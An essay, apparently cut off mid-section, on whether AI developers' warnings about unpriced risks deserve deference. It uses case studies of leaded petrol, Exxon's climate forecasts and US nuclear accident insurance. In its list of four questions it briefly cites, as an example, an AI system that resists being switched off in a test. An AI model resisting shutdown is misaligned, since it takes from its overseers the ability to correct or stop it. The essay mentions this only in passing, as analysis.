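# Do AI developers have epistemic authority over risks that markets do not price?

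## Authority on a risk, and risks without a price

A person has epistemic authority on a question when others have good reason to believe them because they are better placed to know the answer. Patients, for example, grant doctors this authority on a diagnosis. People who build a technology often have it on how the technology fails, because they run the tests and read the fault reports, usually before any buyer, insurer or investor hears of a problem. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make a larger claim, that their systems could severely harm people who never bought or used them.

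A risk from AI is unpriced if its expected cost does not show up in what buyers, insurers or investors pay. People then cannot learn of the risk from prices, and what developers say may be the best information anyone has. Even if outsiders should believe the developers, it takes a separate argument to show that the developers' word should ever overrule what people choose to buy and sell.

### Being right and being in charge

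In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, a paper about when people should defer to AI systems, Lange (2025) uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. One person is an authority for another, in a given domain and at a given time, if the second correctly believes that the first is able and prepared to help them find out what they want to know. The first person must be able to help because they are in a much better position to know. An engineer can therefore be an authority for an investor but not for a colleague who knows just as much. Because an authority must also be prepared to help, an engineer who knows of a fault but keeps quiet is not an authority for the public, which cannot rely on knowledge the engineer does not share.

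Philosophers disagree about how far to defer to an authority. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons. The usual argument for this is that if someone reliably does better than you, mixing in your own opinion only makes you less accurate. Lange prefers to add the authority's judgment to one's other evidence. He would have people hold back from deferring when a claim lies outside the authority's proven domain, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence the authority probably missed. Lange's view seems to fit AI developers' warnings better, because developers seldom have a track record on the particular harm they warn of and usually have money at stake.

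Even complete deference about a risk would leave open who decides what to do about it. Decision authority is the right or power to settle what is done, and being believed does not confer it. In a 2006 exchange on Cato Unbound, the philosopher David Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan debated whether people who understand economics should have more political weight. Estlund called the step from knowing best to ruling the "expert/boss fallacy" and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Some further premise has to connect the two. The obvious one, that whoever knows best may make and enforce the law, would give Catholics a right to rule if Catholicism were true, and if they were strong enough, only they would need to be convinced that it was. Estlund instead requires that a claim to expertise be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including reasonable people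 who are wrong.

Caplan replied that majorities boss people around as well. Estlund agreed, and in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) he accepted that "what makes you boss?" can sometimes have a good answer. His argument also applies less strongly to technical claims than to moral ones, because reasonable people with different views can all accept that a valve engineer knows valves. But the engineer's expertise supports only the prediction that the valve will probably stick. Whether to shut the plant depends on what the plant is worth and to whom.

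Epistemic authority is enough to inform a choice, but overriding one also takes decision authority, which has to come from a statute, a court order, a contract that gives an engineer a veto, or ownership. A company already has the right to withhold its own product, but if it wants its competitors' products withheld too, it needs a power that belongs to someone else.

### The case for prices

The best-known argument for leaving such choices to the market is about knowledge. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can use facts that no single mind holds. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose the experts. But he argued that an economy also depends on everyday facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts are local and soon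 go out of date. Statistics omit them because compiling a statistic means combining things that differ in place and quality. A central board could not gather them in time to use them.

Prices let people respond to a change without knowing what caused it. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin dries up. The few people who know about it change what they buy, the price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise or turn to substitutes, whose makers also adjust. Hardly any of them know, or need to know, which of the two happened.

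Information about danger can spread in the same way. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) describe how insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, and the owners fitted new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. The owners did not have to study storms, because the premium already reflected what the insurers knew.

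Anyone who wants to overrule a market on the strength of expert knowledge has to answer Hayek's argument, because experts may understand a technology perfectly and still have little idea what its users would lose without it. But his argument assumes, as in his example of tin, that everyone who uses a resource pays for it and that people who learn of a shortage have a reason to act on the news. If the users of a technology do not pay for the damage it causes, or the people who know about the damage do not act, nothing causes the price to change.

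### How a price can miss a harm

The most familiar way is that the harm falls on outsiders. Economists call a cost that lands on people outside the transaction an externality. Tomei and colleagues write the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely returns might vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of that variation. E(X) is the investor's own return. Damage to strangers enters the sum only if someone deliberately includes it, or if a fine or a lawsuit turns it into a cost for the firm.

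In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh applies this to the most extreme case. The people with most to lose from extinction are mostly not yet born. They cannot bargain, buy insurance or sue, so no market shows what they would pay for survival. Leigh adds that a firm keeps the profit from a more capable product, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals and later generations, so private investment is skewed towards capability.

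Liability law is supposed to make firms pay for the losses they cause outsiders, but a court can take no more than a firm owns. A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, and if that harm occurs, the victims bear the losses those assets do not cover.

Insiders may also hide what they know. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, or an engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement, may give buyers and insurers no sign of a known risk.

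Insurers also have trouble pricing new risks because they set premiums from past losses. Leigh puts the yearly chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, based on long records. A new technology has no such records, so insurers may decline to cover it, as private insurers did with the largest nuclear accidents. Tomei and colleagues argue that AI is especially hard to insure because insurers cannot see inside the systems well enough to find their weak points, and because many firms build on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from several industries at once. No one would survive to collect on a policy against human extinction, so there is no financial reason to buy one.

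The gap between expected harm and expected liability is easiest to see for a judgment-proof firm. Suppose a firm with $10 billion of assets has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. The firm can lose no more than its $10 billion, so its expected liability is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. Now suppose a safety measure costing $100 million a year would halve the chance of harm.

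| | Society as a whole | The firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected yearly loss without the measure | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Yearly saving from the measure | $500 million | $5 million |
| Result after paying $100 million | gain of $400 million | loss of $95 million |
| Yearly chance of disaster above which the measure pays | 0.02% | 2% |

The last row shows how large the chance must be before half of it, multiplied by the loss, exceeds $100 million. For any yearly chance between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50, a firm that counts only its own money will refuse a measure worth buying. Real firms also fear losing customers, and their directors care about their reputations and perhaps about the harm itself. However, the example assumes that a court would always find the firm liable, which overstates its incentive to act. A law that made the firm insure the full trillion would make it bear the whole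 $1 billion, provided that some insurer knew the odds and could pay such a claim.

Economists can value a harm that has no market. They look at what people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of death. Someone who would pay $5,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying implicitly values a statistical life at $5 million. Leigh reports that the economist Charles Jones used such values to estimate how much society should spend on reducing the existential risk from AI. In Jones's baseline case, where people give no weight to future generations, the answer was more than 8 per cent of GDP every year.

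All these calculations depend on a probability. If the true chance in the example were 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the safety measure would save society $50 million and cost twice as much. The people who built the system are the most likely to know which figure is closer.

### When experience makes for good judgment

Whether AI developers know about a risk depends on what they have had a chance to learn. Daniel Kahneman had long studied the errors of expert intuition and Gary Klein its successes, but they found that they mostly agreed when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together. The paper gives two conditions for skilled judgment. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders meet both conditions when they sense that a building is about to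 collapse, as do nurses who spot an infection in a newborn before a blood test detects it. Stock-pickers do not, because public information that predicted a share's performance would already be in its price. Long-range political forecasters don't either. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

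Even good experts are reliable on only some of the tasks in their field. Auditors who are reliable on accounts receivable may do much worse at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. For builders, the important division is between mechanism claims and outcome claims. A mechanism claim is about how a system works or fails, for instance that a seal stiffens in the cold. It often describes a failure mode, which is a specific way the system can stop working as it should. An outcome claim is about what will happen in the world, for instance that AI will kill everyone with probability 10 per cent. Engineers can test the claim about the seal in an afternoon, and they get good at making such claims by being wrong many times over a career. Nobody has ever had that kind of feedback on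 a forecast of human extinction.

Leigh cites a survey that asked 2,778 published AI researchers for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. Kahneman and Klein's conditions give only weak grounds for treating these answers as skilled judgment, but they don't show whether the answers are too high or too low. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a developer can calculate a risk instead. But some of the inputs to a calculation about something that has never happened will be intuitions.

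How confident the experts sound is little help, because confidence depends largely on how coherent the evidence is and much less on how good it is. Confidence also varies with a person's distance from the technology. MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that the people who produce the knowledge behind a technology have considerable doubts about it, while those who use or manage the technology, and take the knowledge on trust, have few. The trough is this middle group's low uncertainty. Uncertainty rises again among people who are hostile to the technology or shut out of it, so trust does not simply fall with distance.

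MacKenzie had earlier studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, where political needs helped to drive efforts to establish their accuracy. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president in 1964, was on the far side of the trough, among supporters of a rival technology. He favored bombers and made the missiles' doubtful accuracy a campaign issue. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe seems closer to the near side, among those who produce the knowledge. She told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Behind the climate hype*, that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them", though she still relies on them.

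The trough is a schematic drawing based on several pieces of research, not a measured curve. Where the pattern holds, buyers who talk mainly to managers and sales staff will hear more certainty than the engineers feel, and the engineers' doubts are new information to the market. But to people far from the work, an engineer's doubts and an opponent's can sound much the same.

### How sure is sure enough

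If the engineers have good evidence of a fault but no proof, whether they should call the system unsafe depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Evidence good enough for the buckles would not be good enough for the drug. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgment depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

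The standard objection is that scientists need not accept a hypothesis, because they can report its probability and let others choose. Rudner answered that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about what that probability is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

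Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds the problem earlier in the research. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. When toxicologists dose laboratory animals with a chemical such as dioxin, they must choose how large a difference in cancer rates counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Scientists make similar choices when they gather and interpret data, and the public never sees most of them. The philosopher Ernan McMullin had argued that those who apply the science should weigh the consequences. Douglas replies that people act on what scientists affirm, and that decision-makers cannot weigh risks they have never heard of.

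The firm with $10 billion shows how far the threshold can shift. Suppose its engineers suspect a fault. If the fault is real, the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, and if it is not, there is no danger. The measure costs $100 million either way and saves society $500 million if the fault is real, so society should want it if the fault is more than 20 per cent likely. An engineer who waits to be 95 per cent sure before saying anything is letting a convention about evidence decide a question about lives and money. The firm would have no financial reason to adopt the measure even if the fault were certain, because it would spend $100 million to save itself only $5 million.

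The engineers are the best judges of how likely the fault is. But the 20 per cent comes from weighing the cost of the measure against the harm it averts, and the engineers have no special standing on how a community should make that trade-off. The word "safe" covers both judgments, so a builder who says only "safe" or "unsafe" has made the second judgment for everyone.

### Four questions for a builder's claim

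Builders' warnings, and their reassurances too, can be sorted with four questions.

1. Is it a mechanism claim or an outcome claim? Many warnings join one to the other. That a system resists being switched off in a test is something its developers can observe. What happens after such a system goes on sale depends also on customers, rivals and governments, about whom the developers may know no more than anyone else.
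2. Has the claimant had feedback on similar claims? Years in the field are a poor substitute for predictions that came out true or false.
3. Which way do the claimant's interests pull? A warning that costs the speaker sales or a job deserves more weight than a reassurance that protects them. The direction is not always obvious, since a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is, or invite rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.
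4. Can outsiders check it? Firms often say that openness would give away their technology. Tomei and colleagues suggest audits as a middle course, in which an independent examiner assesses the risk while the technical details stay secure. If the auditor publishes the findings, buyers and insurers can use them whether or not they trust the firm.

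## Leaded petrol and Exxon's climate projections

Drivers who bought leaded petrol paid for a smoother engine but not for the lead from the exhaust. For most of the twentieth century, they also paid nothing for the warming that burning petrol causes. People working for the companies were well placed to learn about both harms, but the answers to the four questions about a builder's claim differ greatly between the two cases.

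### The engineers and their additive

An engine knocks when part of the fuel in a cylinder ignites at the wrong moment. Knocking wastes power and limits how far designers can raise the compression. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried a fuel containing tetraethyl lead on 9 December 1921, and the engine ran more quietly and with more power. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues did the work under Charles Kettering, the company's head of research. General Motors began selling the fuel in February 1923 under the name Ethyl and left the word "lead" off the label.

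Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) uses government archives to reconstruct how officials and companies handled the risk. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One of the Service's directors opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested getting the data from industry. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, the head of the Service, asked DuPont, which was to make the additive, whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that the question had received serious thought but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". The companies were still confident that the average street would have too little lead for anyone to detect.

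Midgley knew a great deal about what tetraethyl lead did inside an engine cylinder, but he had no feedback to test claims about how much lead would collect in a street or what it would do to the people living there.

General Motors then paid for a study and had the US Bureau of Mines carry it out, because it expected the public to distrust a private one. Kettering asked the Bureau not to issue its usual progress reports to the press. By June 1924 the company had also won the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the newly formed Ethyl Corporation asked for its own contract to include the word "approval", and the Bureau agreed, which gave Ethyl a veto over government research.

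In late October 1924, tetraethyl lead killed five of the 49 men at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, within five days and left 35 others with tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Men had already died at Dayton and at DuPont's plant at Deepwater, New Jersey, which the workers called the House of the Butterflies because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths, while Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts 17 or more.

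The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines announced that it had found no real danger to the public in its experiments with exhaust gases. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel anyway. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the liquid to show reporters how safe it was. About a year earlier, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

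### The conference of May 1925

Cumming called industry, labour and public health experts to Washington on 20 May 1925. The companies argued that tetraethyl lead saved fuel, that progress always carries some risk, and that the men who died had ignored instructions. Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

Their strongest critic was Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale. He expected the poisoning to develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading authorities on lead poisoning, pointed out that an owner can control conditions inside a factory, but nobody can control them across a whole country.

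Neither critic had measurements of how exhaust lead affected the public. But Hamilton had studied lead industries for years, and she said that even the strictest control had never removed all the danger from any of them. The engineers Midgley and Kettering had made the product, but they lacked this kind of feedback and were laymen on the health question, where Hamilton was the expert.

An outsider at the conference would still have struggled to see this, because most public health professionals did not support a ban. The president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics did not justify one. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings if the fuel was dangerous. The public did not know that Hayhurst was also a consultant to Ethyl. He had written of "complete safety" in an unsigned editorial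 for the *American Journal of Public Health*. In a private letter six days before the conference, he said he could agree with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of the human body, but he feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions.

Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote privately that the more he worked with it, the more confused he became about whether it was a public health hazard. He was convinced that there was some hazard, but he asked the recipient to keep his remarks confidential, and the public heard only the companies' confident claims. MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts doubts like Flinn's in someone close to the research.

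### Use until someone shows harm

The most influential speaker was Robert Kehoe, a young physician from the University of Cincinnati whom Kettering had hired in 1924 to investigate the poisonings. Kehoe told the conference that the company would immediately stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed "an actual danger to the public". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces how this offer became a working rule for the next four decades. The historian Alan Loeb named it the Kehoe rule.

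This rule has some merit. Henderson wanted the opposite, that nobody could introduce a substance like tetraethyl lead until someone had proved it harmless. Taken literally, Henderson's rule would block almost everything. A defender of leaded petrol later objected that nobody can be absolutely certain any substance is safe, and that critics who demanded proof of safety never defined "proof".

But Kehoe's rule is reasonable only if harm appears fairly soon and somebody other than the seller is looking for it. Neither was true of lead, and Loeb reasoned that the company had been right to keep selling it if it was harmless, but that if it was harmful, the public would carry the risk for the many years it took to prove the harm. In Douglas's terms, the rule reduced false alarms but allowed missed dangers, and the people who would suffer from a missed danger had not agreed to that.

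The conference did secure one independent study. After Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, a committee of university and public health experts examined 252 men in about seven months. Of these, 134 drove or serviced vehicles running on leaded petrol, 57 did the same jobs with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided regulations controlled how firms distributed and used the fuel.

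A study of that size could not have settled much. Even if none of the 134 men had fallen ill, the true rate of illness could still, by the usual 95 per cent standard, have been about 2 in 100, or 20,000 people for every million exposed. The subjects were also all adult men with at most a few years of exposure, whereas leaded petrol hurt children most. The committee warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease "of a less obvious character", and urged Congress to pay for further research. According to Environmental History's *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many of its members thought the study "half baked". The press nevertheless treated the study as showing that leaded petrol was safe, and sales resumed in 1926.

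Congress never paid for the research. Kehoe argued that the industry should cover the cost instead, and it did. Lead companies built and equipped his laboratory and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Needleman writes that industry provided virtually all the money for lead research for the next 50 years, and that most of it went to Kehoe. The critics therefore had to prove harm while the industry owned nearly all the evidence.

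Kehoe's methods can explain why he kept finding that lead was safe, even if he committed no fraud. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant who did not, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the second group had also been exposed, he went to a farming village in Mexico and found lead there too. The villagers were eating from pottery that contained lead, but he dismissed this. The air in his laboratory was also contaminated. Kehoe was probably right when he told a Senate hearing in 1966 that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". But like the physician who spread typhoid on his own hands, he gained that experience using a method that kept confirming what he already believed.

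### Clair Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, ended Kehoe's dominance of the subject. He was measuring isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, and he kept finding more lead in his chemicals, and in soil and ice, than theory predicted. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep stray lead out of his samples. Then he looked for things that industry had not touched, such as mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific, and old layers of Greenland ice.

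In a 1965 paper, Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. He put the natural level of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, against more than 1 in American cities, a 2,000-fold rise. Kehoe had shown that lead was common in people and called the levels he found normal. Patterson replied that they were only typical and could still be doing harm.

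Patterson also rejected the idea that a person either has lead poisoning or does not. Kehoe had said that young children did not become ill with less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood. That is more than 20 times the level at which US health authorities now refer a child for follow-up. Patterson argued that the body responds by degrees, so lead could do damage at levels well below those at which a doctor would notice anything.

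Kehoe, one of the paper's reviewers, recommended publishing it because he thought it would expose Patterson's ignorance. Patterson said that visitors from Ethyl offered him money for research that would suit the company. He said that when he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that some of his institute's trustees tried to have him fired.

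Removing lead from petrol took regulation as well as better evidence. In 1925 Cumming had told the conference that no federal law gave his Service power over substances like tetraethyl lead, even if they proved harmful. By 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency had such a power, and it proposed limits that year. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing it to act without irrefutable evidence of harm. That reading reversed Kehoe's rule, and the official who drafted the proposal struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly. Part of the later fall in lead exposure was a by-product of other rules. *Testing the Dose–Response Specification in Epidemiology* reports that average lead in Americans' blood fell from 17.1 to 2.0 micrograms per decilitre over about 25 years, and that much of the fall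 came from catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9. The researchers used blood tests from 11,616 young children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016, inferred levels back to 1940 from petrol sales, and applied published figures for the effect of lead on IQ. The figures before 1976 therefore come from a model. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes, but petrol was the main source for most of the period. Duke University's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) reports a follow-up in which the same researchers linked the exposure to higher rates of depression and anxiety.

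### What Exxon's scientists projected

The companies' experts gave the public an assurance about leaded petrol that was wrong, whereas Exxon's scientists made climate forecasts that were mostly right. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal company documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. They found 16 global temperature forecasts in all that included the rise in carbon dioxide they were based on, in documents dated from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of these forecasts, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside researchers.

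The study compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019, in two ways. The simpler test looks at warming per decade. But a forecaster can understand the climate perfectly and still miss on that test by guessing wrong about how much fuel people will burn. The second test corrects for this by dividing the warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap:

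implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming in degrees Celsius, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose modellers assume that carbon dioxide will rise from 340 to 440 parts per million, a forcing of about 1.38, and their model predicts 0.9°C of warming. Carbon dioxide reaches only 410, a forcing of about 1.00, and the world warms by 0.65°C. The forecast was more than a third too high, but the physics was right, because the implied response is about 2.4°C per doubling in both cases.

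The second test comes close to testing the mechanism claim alone, while the first also tests a forecast of what people will do. A forecast passed if it differed from the observations by no more than the statistical margin of error.

| Forecasts that passed | Warming per decade | Warming for a given forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting all 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| Counting each of 12 graphs and tables once | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

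This produced the study's headline range of 63 to 83 per cent. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04, compared with an average of 0.19°C across eighteen academic and government projections. They also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

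A critic could object that seven of the 16 projections came from a single 1985 model, so they are far from independent tests, and that forecasts with wide error bars pass more easily. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, which can't show that the company kept a secret. Two of the three authors disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported divestment campaigns, and the study's record lists the Rockefeller Family Fund as a funder. However, Supran and colleagues got the same results when they used only the company's own models, and other researchers can repeat the comparison because the documents and temperature records are public.

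### What the company said

A 1988 internal Exxon memo set out a public strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven" models or on "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. The company also said well into the 2000s that scientists could not yet tell how much of the warming people were causing.

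Exxon's scientists had also been uncertain, but only about how much warming to expect. Their average projection had a margin of about 21 per cent, so its range excluded zero warming, and none of them suggested that human-caused warming would not happen.

Exxon rejects the charge. Its spokesman Todd Spitler said that "those who suggest 'we knew' are wrong" and that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists (Los Angeles Times, *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it*, 2023). He told Scientific American that Exxon's climate research had led to nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 peer-reviewed publications open to the public. Exxon also won a 2019 case in New York accusing it of misleading people over climate change (University of Notre Dame, *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*).

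The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. The study mainly found that Exxon knew about as much as academic scientists did, which is close to saying that it kept pace with them. Exxon can also fairly answer the charge that it hid the science by pointing to its published research. But this does little to rebut the charge that its executives contradicted the science, because the company's own scientists had published much of it by then.

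### What an outsider could have checked

In 1925 nobody outside the industry could have shown that leaded petrol would harm children at low doses. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, the ability to measure such small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But an outsider could have seen that the companies' assurance had little basis. Newspapers had reported the deaths, and Henderson had said publicly that Ethyl was paying for the Bureau of Mines study. Outsiders could also have checked Howard's argument that the country needed the additive. Kovarik, in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, writes that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative, although rival companies had begun selling high-octane fuel without lead. A careful buyer or city official could have discounted the assurance without knowing that it was false.

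An outsider could have checked Exxon's public statements against the scientific literature, which included academic and government projections and some of the company's own. Outsiders could not see Exxon's internal material. The company had marked a 1982 briefing containing one of its forecasts as proprietary, and journalists did not reveal its memos until 2015. An employee could have leaked them earlier, but with little legal protection.

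Climate scientists would have learned very little from the memos, but everyone else would have learned that the company's managers had heard the same forecast from their own staff. The staff's forecast is hard to dismiss as alarmism because it went against the company's interest. Investors had a particular use for the company's research because it included an estimate of how much carbon people could still emit while keeping warming below 2°C, and a limit like that could leave oil reserves worthless. The estimated range was consistent with recent estimates. Supran and colleagues know of no occasion when the company warned its investors about this risk.

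If Exxon had been completely open about its climate projections, its shares might have fallen and voters might have asked for a carbon tax sooner. But openness alone would not have made drivers pay for the damage from burning petrol.

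## Nuclear accident probabilities and the insurers

American power companies that wanted to build nuclear reactors in the 1950s needed insurance because one bad accident could bankrupt them, whereas nobody made petrol sellers insure against the harm from lead or global warming. However, insurers had no records of reactor accidents from which to set a premium.

At Congress's request, Brookhaven National Laboratory studied how bad a nuclear accident could be for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the worst case described in the 1957 study, WASH-740, a reactor would lose its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the building meant to contain the radioactivity would fail. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report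 (WASH-740)*.

The AEC also polled experts on how likely such an accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC settled on about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some experts refused to give a number because they thought the probability was unknowable.

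If the chance of the worst accident was one in a million a year, the expected property damage from it was only $7,000 per reactor each year. A power company could easily have paid several times that. But insurers couldn't rule out a chance of one in a thousand, and a $7 billion claim was far more than they could pay. They pooled their resources and offered $60 million of cover per reactor, less than 1 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

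### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act, which became law in September 1957, required owners of large reactors to buy the available private insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

Congress has since replaced the government's share with a charge on the industry. Owners now carry $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The U.S. Code (2018) ties this first layer to the most that private insurers will sell. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner pays a share of the excess, which forms a second layer. The two layers total about $16.1 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a yearly maximum of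 $24.7 million for each of 95 reactors, or $2.3 billion in all, so collecting the whole second layer would take nearly seven years. Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit, and the Act does not specify where that money would come from. Congress extended the arrangement for 40 years in 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). WASH-740's $7 billion is about $80 billion in today's money, five times the present limit.

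Only the first layer has a market price. Owners pay nothing for the second until one of them has a large accident, and then careful owners owe as much per reactor as careless ones. This at least gives owners a reason to monitor each other.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because a firm that does not have to pay for its largest possible losses can sell electricity for less than its full cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits the cap with encouraging private investment, and the cap could hardly have done that unless investors valued it.

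Defenders reply that no accident has caused damage exceeding the first layer of coverage. They also argue that victims might be worse off without the Act, since a reactor's owner could well be unable to pay the damages after a disaster, and the Act makes all the other owners contribute.

The lack of large claims is weak evidence that the cap is not a subsidy, because a guarantee against a rare disaster costs nothing in most years. The cap's defenders have a better argument in pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what an owner can lose. The cap is plainly a subsidy compared with a law that made owners insure the whole loss, but it may not be much of one compared with ordinary liability law. The size of the subsidy also depends on the probability of an accident. The 1957 cap left about $6.4 billion of Brookhaven's worst case uncovered. That protection was worth $6,400 a year per reactor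 if the annual chance of such an accident was one in a million, and $640,000 if it was one in 10,000.

### Building a probability from parts

Early attempts to calculate the probability went badly. Brookhaven's 1965 update of WASH-740 raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, mainly because reactors had grown. To put that death toll in context, the AEC paid for a formal probability estimate, which was no more than one major accident in 500 years of operation. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. The AEC did not release any of the update.

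A few years later, engineers argued about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. General Electric, which made reactors, said less than once in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff said once in 1,000, about 400 billion times as often. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

Probabilistic risk assessment derives such figures from the failure rates of parts. Analysts first list the faults that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe. For each fault they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. They take each system's chance of failure from a fault tree, which traces the failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Finally, they multiply the probabilities along each branch, add up the branches that end in a melted core, and estimate how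 much radioactivity would escape and whom it would reach. Bell Labs invented fault trees in 1962 for a missile programme, and NASA adopted them but then backed away because the resulting figures were so uncertain.

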